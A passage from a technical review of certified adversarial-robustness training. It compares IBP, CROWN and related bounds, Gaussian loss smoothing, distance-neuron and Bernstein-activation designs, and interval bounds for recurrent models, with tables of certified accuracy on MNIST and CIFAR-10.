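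The paper also reports results for two seven-layer networks, DM-Medium and DM-Large. DM-Large has twice as many channels and a fifth convolution in place of one fully connected layer. The table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for training without any ordinary loss.

| Radius | Training | DM-Medium | DM-Large | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 46.14 | 44.79 | −1.35 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 50.43 | 53.97 | +3.54 |
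| 8/255 | IBP | 28.02 | 28.78 | +0.76 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 31.00 | 33.06 | +2.06 |

The larger network gained more from CROWN-IBP at both radii. With two other mixtures of ordinary and robust loss, it again gained more in both cases at 2/255, but in only one at 8/255. At 2/255, part of the difference may come from certification, because the CROWN-IBP networks also had the tighter bounds at test time. At 8/255, both methods end with the IBP loss, so the linear bounds can only have helped by giving training a better start. Better initialisation and batch normalisation later provided much of the same benefit with less computation.

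On CIFAR-10, the dense and residual networks of Xu and colleagues gained less from CROWN-IBP than CNN7 did.

### Tighter bounds have usually given worse networks

Training with linear bounds from start to finish has mostly worked less well than training with IBP. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five kinds of bound, using the same one for training and certification. They ranked the bounds by tightness by applying each to the same normally trained MNIST network at many values of ε and measuring the area under the certified-accuracy curve. This score compares different bounds on one network, unlike τ, which compares IBP with the exact range.

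The table includes two bounds not yet described. hBox handles linear layers and stable ReLUs exactly and uses plain intervals for unstable ReLUs. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. "CROWN-IBP" here means the version that never switches to IBP bounds. The last two columns give certified accuracy in percent for a three-layer network on MNIST and a four-layer network on CIFAR-10.

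| Bound | Tightness score | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory |

IBP was best in five of the six settings tested. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), where CROWN-IBP was ahead by 0.7 points.

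The most puzzling result is that training with hBox ended with certified accuracy nine points lower than training with IBP on CIFAR-10. hBox's bounds are tighter than IBP's on any network, so it can certify every image that IBP can. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox could therefore never end in lower certified accuracy, so training must have failed to find networks with higher certified accuracy that exist.

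CROWN has no such guarantee. For a four-layer network trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training* reports a certified accuracy of 26.7% with IBP bounds and 17.3% with CROWN. On MNIST at 0.3, it reports 89.3% with IBP and 34.7% with CROWN. One likely cause is CROWN's lower line, which can be negative although a ReLU's output never is. In the example above, the line alone allows h₂ to be as low as −0.1, which IBP rules out. If training has already removed most of the opposing paths, CROWN gains little from tracking the inputs and can lose more through its lines.

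### Jumps and fragile slopes in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues explain the failures by whether the loss changes smoothly with the weights and how complicated its shape is.

CROWN's loss has jumps because its lower line switches between 0 and z. For example, the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight, has a true minimum of 1 for every w up to 1, and IBP computes it exactly. CROWN also gives 1 when w is zero or negative, but once w is slightly positive, the lower line becomes z and the bound drops almost to 0. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, which doesn't reflect a nearby jump, so a step can cross the jump, and the slope on the other side may not lead back. hBox also has jumps, at the points where a ReLU changes between stable and unstable, but IBP and DeepZ have none.

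The second property, sensitivity, describes how the bounds respond when a training step moves the first layer's weights. IBP's bounds change along straight-line pieces, however deep the network is. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) is a fraction with the weights in both its top and its bottom. The next layer adds up many such fractions, and the results go into new fractions at the next ReLU. For k weight layers with M neurons each, the bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can be as high as

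2 × 3^(k−2) × M^(k−1)

With 100 neurons per layer, this limit is 60,000 for three layers and about 5 × 10¹⁴ for seven. A real loss may be far simpler than the limit allows. Still, the formula suggests that although tighter bounds lose less precision with depth, they could make the loss of a deep network much harder to minimise.

IBP is the only one of the five bounds that has neither problem, which fits its lead in the experiments. But the bounds also differ in other ways, so Jovanović and colleagues tested modified versions of IBP on the three-layer MNIST network. In one, they widened every interval by a fixed amount ω on each side before each ReLU. Certified accuracy fell from 85.4% at ω = 0.01 to 80.0% at ω = 1 and 45.4% at ω = 3. Looser bounds therefore do harm training when the loss has no jumps.

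A second version widened the intervals by an amount that was less than ω but jumped as the bounds changed. With few jumps, it beat the smooth version and reached 73.8% at ω = 3. With jumps a thousand times as frequent, it reached only 57.0% at ω = 1, even though its bounds were tighter than the smooth version's. Jumps can therefore outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds, but only if they are frequent enough.

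The researchers also tried to repair the tighter bounds directly, but none of the repaired versions beat IBP. For example, fixing CROWN's lower line at z removes the switching but creates a new jump where a neuron becomes dead.

### Smoothing the loss with random noise

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the tight bounds and changed the loss instead. They replaced the loss at the current weights θ with its average over randomly altered weights:

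smoothed loss(θ) = average of L(θ + e), with e drawn from a Gaussian distribution

The averaging turns sharp drops in the loss into slopes that gradient descent can follow, and it makes narrow dips shallower. The sharp drops remain if there is too little noise, while too much noise flattens the whole loss.

Computing the average exactly is impossible, so Balauca and colleagues tried two approximations, PGPE and RGS. PGPE evaluates the loss at 256 altered copies of the weights and moves the weights towards the changes that lowered it. It uses no gradients, so it takes the jumps into account, but it is extremely slow. RGS averages the ordinary gradients at two altered copies and is up to 40 times faster.

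On a three-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, PGPE reversed the ranking of IBP and CROWN (the paper uses DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN). With ordinary gradients, IBP reached 37.7% certified accuracy and CROWN 36.7%. With PGPE, IBP fell to 34.1% and CROWN rose to 39.0%. RGS with CROWN reached 41.1%.

The success of RGS complicates the explanation, because an average of ordinary gradients contains no information about the height of a jump. RGS therefore does not necessarily follow the smoothed loss where there are jumps. Noise in the weights may help in another way, for example by moving training out of poor local minima. RGS does not help every method, however. On MNIST at 0.1, it raised CROWN from 90.0% to 91.9% but lowered IBP from 91.2% to 90.5%.

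### Whether the gains grow with network size

Balauca and colleagues also trained CNN5, a five-layer network, and CNN5-L, which has the same depth but four times as many convolutional channels. The table shows the percentage certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The CNN7 figures come from CTBENCH.

| Network | Parameters | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3 | 6,800 | 37.7 | – | 36.7 | 41.1 |
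| CNN5 | 281,000 | 45.4 | 53.8 | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | – | 56.4 | – | 59.3 |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | 56.0 | 64.4 | – | – |

The extra channels in CNN5-L added 2.6 points over CNN5 with MTL-IBP and 4.4 with the smoothed CROWN loss, whose lead over MTL-IBP grew from 1.1 to 3.0 points. One would expect this if loose bounds were limiting wider networks. But on MNIST at 0.1, the lead shrank from 0.9 points to 0.4. MNIST leaves less room for improvement, since both methods certify about 97% of the images, but the lead was also a smaller share of the remaining errors in the wider network.

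The evidence on depth is weaker. The gain over plain IBP grew from 3.5 points on CNN3 to 9.5 on CNN5, and Balauca and colleagues conclude that the advantage of smoothing increases with depth. However, CNN5 also has about 40 times as many parameters as CNN3, and most of its gain came from the tighter bounds, which beat IBP by 7.8 points without smoothing. So the paradox did not occur on this network even without added noise, at a small radius and with a complete verifier.

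The most relevant experiment for larger networks would train CNN7 and then a deeper network in the same way, but Balauca and colleagues found that CNN7 required too much compute. Even CNN5 took about 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch on CIFAR-10, or roughly 350 GPU-hours for the usual 160 epochs, compared with just over three for MTL-IBP. RGS only doubles the compute, so most of it comes from CROWN itself. The smoothed CNN5-L beats a CNN7 trained with plain IBP by more than three points, with less than a tenth of the parameters, but it is five points behind a CNN7 trained with MTL-IBP.

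At larger radii, tight bounds did not help on their own. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CNN5 reached 25.3% with the smoothed CROWN loss and 29.1% with IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised the smoothed CROWN result to 29.3%, slightly below MTL-IBP's 29.6%. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii create so many unstable neurons that a network needs IBP's strict regularisation to be certifiable at all. Kaulen and colleagues still describe IBP-based training as the best-performing approach, despite its loose bounds.

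### Neurons that measure distance

Instead of tightening the bounds, researchers can change the layers so that simple intervals work better. Zhang and colleagues proposed one such design in 2021, the ℓ∞-distance net. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products. An ℓ∞-distance neuron instead compares its inputs with a stored pattern w and outputs the largest difference:

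output = max over j of |xⱼ − wⱼ| + b

If each input changes by at most r, each difference changes by at most r, and so does the largest difference. The output's interval therefore has a radius of at most r, however many inputs there are. The same holds at every layer, so each score can move by at most ε, however deep the network is. If the correct class leads by more than 2ε, the network is robust, and proving this requires no bound propagation.

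Shrinking the weights of an ordinary network also keeps intervals short, but it weakens the signal. A distance neuron can pass on an input unchanged. For example, if the inputs lie between 0 and 1, a neuron with w₁ = −10, every other wⱼ = 0 and b = −10 outputs exactly x₁. A deeper distance net can therefore copy a shallower one without lengthening any interval.

The design limits the whole network to functions whose output changes no faster than the inputs do, so it can't amplify a small difference between two classes. It is also hard to train because, for each example, only the input that differs most from its pattern value affects a neuron's output, so the gradient reaches just one of the neuron's pattern values. Jovanović and colleagues describe the distance nets as competitive with convex relaxations but note that they, too, are hard to optimise, a problem that Zhang and colleagues returned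 to in 2022. The guarantee on interval length holds at any depth, but it doesn't imply that more depth improves accuracy.

### Bernstein activations

Another design uses Bernstein activations, which are polynomials whose shape training can adjust for each neuron. For an input z in [l, u], a polynomial of degree n is a weighted average of n + 1 coefficients c₀, …, c_n, with nonnegative weights that depend on z and add up to 1. Its value therefore lies between the smallest and largest coefficients, which gives an interval bound with very little computation.

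The bound can be loose. With coefficients 0, 1 and 0 on [0, 1], the polynomial is 2z(1 − z), which never exceeds 0.5, but the largest coefficient gives an upper bound of 1. Splitting the interval in the middle makes the bound exact, with coefficients 0, 0.5 and 0.5 on the left half and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the right half. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) recomputes the coefficients in this way whenever a neuron's incoming interval is narrower than the one on which its polynomial is defined.

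However, good bounds on the activation do not solve the main problem, because IBP loses its precision in the linear layers, and BernBRS handles those with the usual interval rule. It gets tighter results by adding linear bounds like CROWN's and splitting the problem into smaller regions. BernBRS is also meant for finding all the inputs that lead to a chosen set of outputs, not for certified training. Albool and Shoukry applied it to large models, including a Bernstein network trained to imitate part of the language model TinyBERT.

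Bernstein activations could still help indirectly by making depth less necessary. A chain of L layers with activations of degree n computes a polynomial of degree up to nᴸ, so five layers of degree 3 can reach degree 243. *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (Albool, Gamal El-Din and colleagues, 2026) proves that the approximation error can shrink exponentially with depth. But the proof assumes that the network can represent the best polynomial of that degree. This is a strong assumption, because a general polynomial of that degree in many variables has far more coefficients than the network has parameters.

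Their experiments use deeper networks than any in certified training. They test residual networks of 5 to 150 layers on two particle-physics datasets. On one, SUSY, a five-layer Bernstein network with 2,226 parameters outperformed a 150-layer ReLU network with 9.8 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the small network's advantage, because the ReLU networks gained little from their depth. On the other dataset, HIGGS, going from 50 to 150 layers raised the ReLU network's score (the chance that it ranks a random signal event above a random background event) from 0.867 to 0.869.

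These experiments measure ordinary performance, so they don't show how a Bernstein network would compare with CNN7 on certified accuracy. A five-layer network that could match a much deeper one would avoid most of the precision loss that depth causes. But a polynomial activation flexible enough to make this possible can also be steep, which would widen the intervals. As with the ramp activation, training could counter this by flattening the polynomial where an image's interval falls.

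### Recurrent networks, where every step acts as a layer

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a stored state after each item, so a thousand-word sequence updates the state a thousand times. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* shows that interval bounds can still be useful over that many steps if the update has the right form, so precision does not always fall exponentially with depth.

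In the models it studies, each step computes

h_t = T_t h_{t−1} + u_t

where h is the state, T_t is a matrix and u_t comes from the new item. As in a deep linear network, IBP loses precision wherever paths through these matrices cancel. It loses none if the matrices are diagonal or have no negative entries.

Mamba, minGRU and one version of S4D, three recent designs for long sequences, use diagonal matrices with entries between 0 and 1. Each number in the state is multiplied only by its own factor, so an earlier step affects the present through just one path, and nothing can cancel. With a factor of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.01 in each new u, the interval's radius levels off at 0.1, however long the sequence is. The true range is just as large, so the interval is exact across time steps. IBP still loses precision when it computes the intervals for T and u from the input, and it can lose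 more when such layers are stacked.

Other recurrences lose precision at every step:

- **Rotating states.** Some versions of S4D use complex numbers, which rotate the state. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the matrix is 0.6 times one with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The real state never moves further than about 4.7ε from zero, but the IBP radius grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step and passes 20,000ε after 50 steps. Enclosing the state in a disk solves this problem, because a rotated disk is still a disk. The disk's radius is then at most π/2 times what it needs to be, and this loss doesn't build up.
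- **Gated cells.** LSTM and GRU, two older designs, mix the numbers in the state through matrices with positive and negative entries. The paper constructs an LSTM with two hidden units whose true range shrinks in proportion to ε, while its IBP interval eventually has a length of at least 0.94 for every ε above zero.

The diagonal models avoid the loss because no step mixes different parts of the state. A convolutional layer has to mix its channels to build up complicated features, so CNN7 can't use this structure directly. Such simple steps are enough for a recurrent network because each one adds new information.

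Training also remains difficult. Parts of the state that forget slowly hardly react within a short training sequence, so a robust loss computed on short sequences can miss uncertainty that builds up later. The researchers added a term that covers any number of repetitions of a passage placed before the text to be classified. On one task, small minGRU-type models trained this way kept more than 80% standard accuracy in every run, and their certified accuracy with the repeated passage was within a few points of that for the text alone. Mamba fell below 78% standard accuracy in two of three runs. These figures can't be compared with CNN7's because the task and the allowed changes differ from those in image classification.

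Lipschitz-based training similarly avoids the problem with rotations, because it limits how much each layer can stretch the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two inputs, and a rotation leaves that distance unchanged. Hu and colleagues (2023) used this approach with residual networks deeper than CNN7. However, its certificates limit the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than the change in each value. To cover every change of up to 2/255 per value on CIFAR-10, a certificate would need a Euclidean radius of about 0.43, so the success of these deeper networks does not carry over directly to interval-based training.
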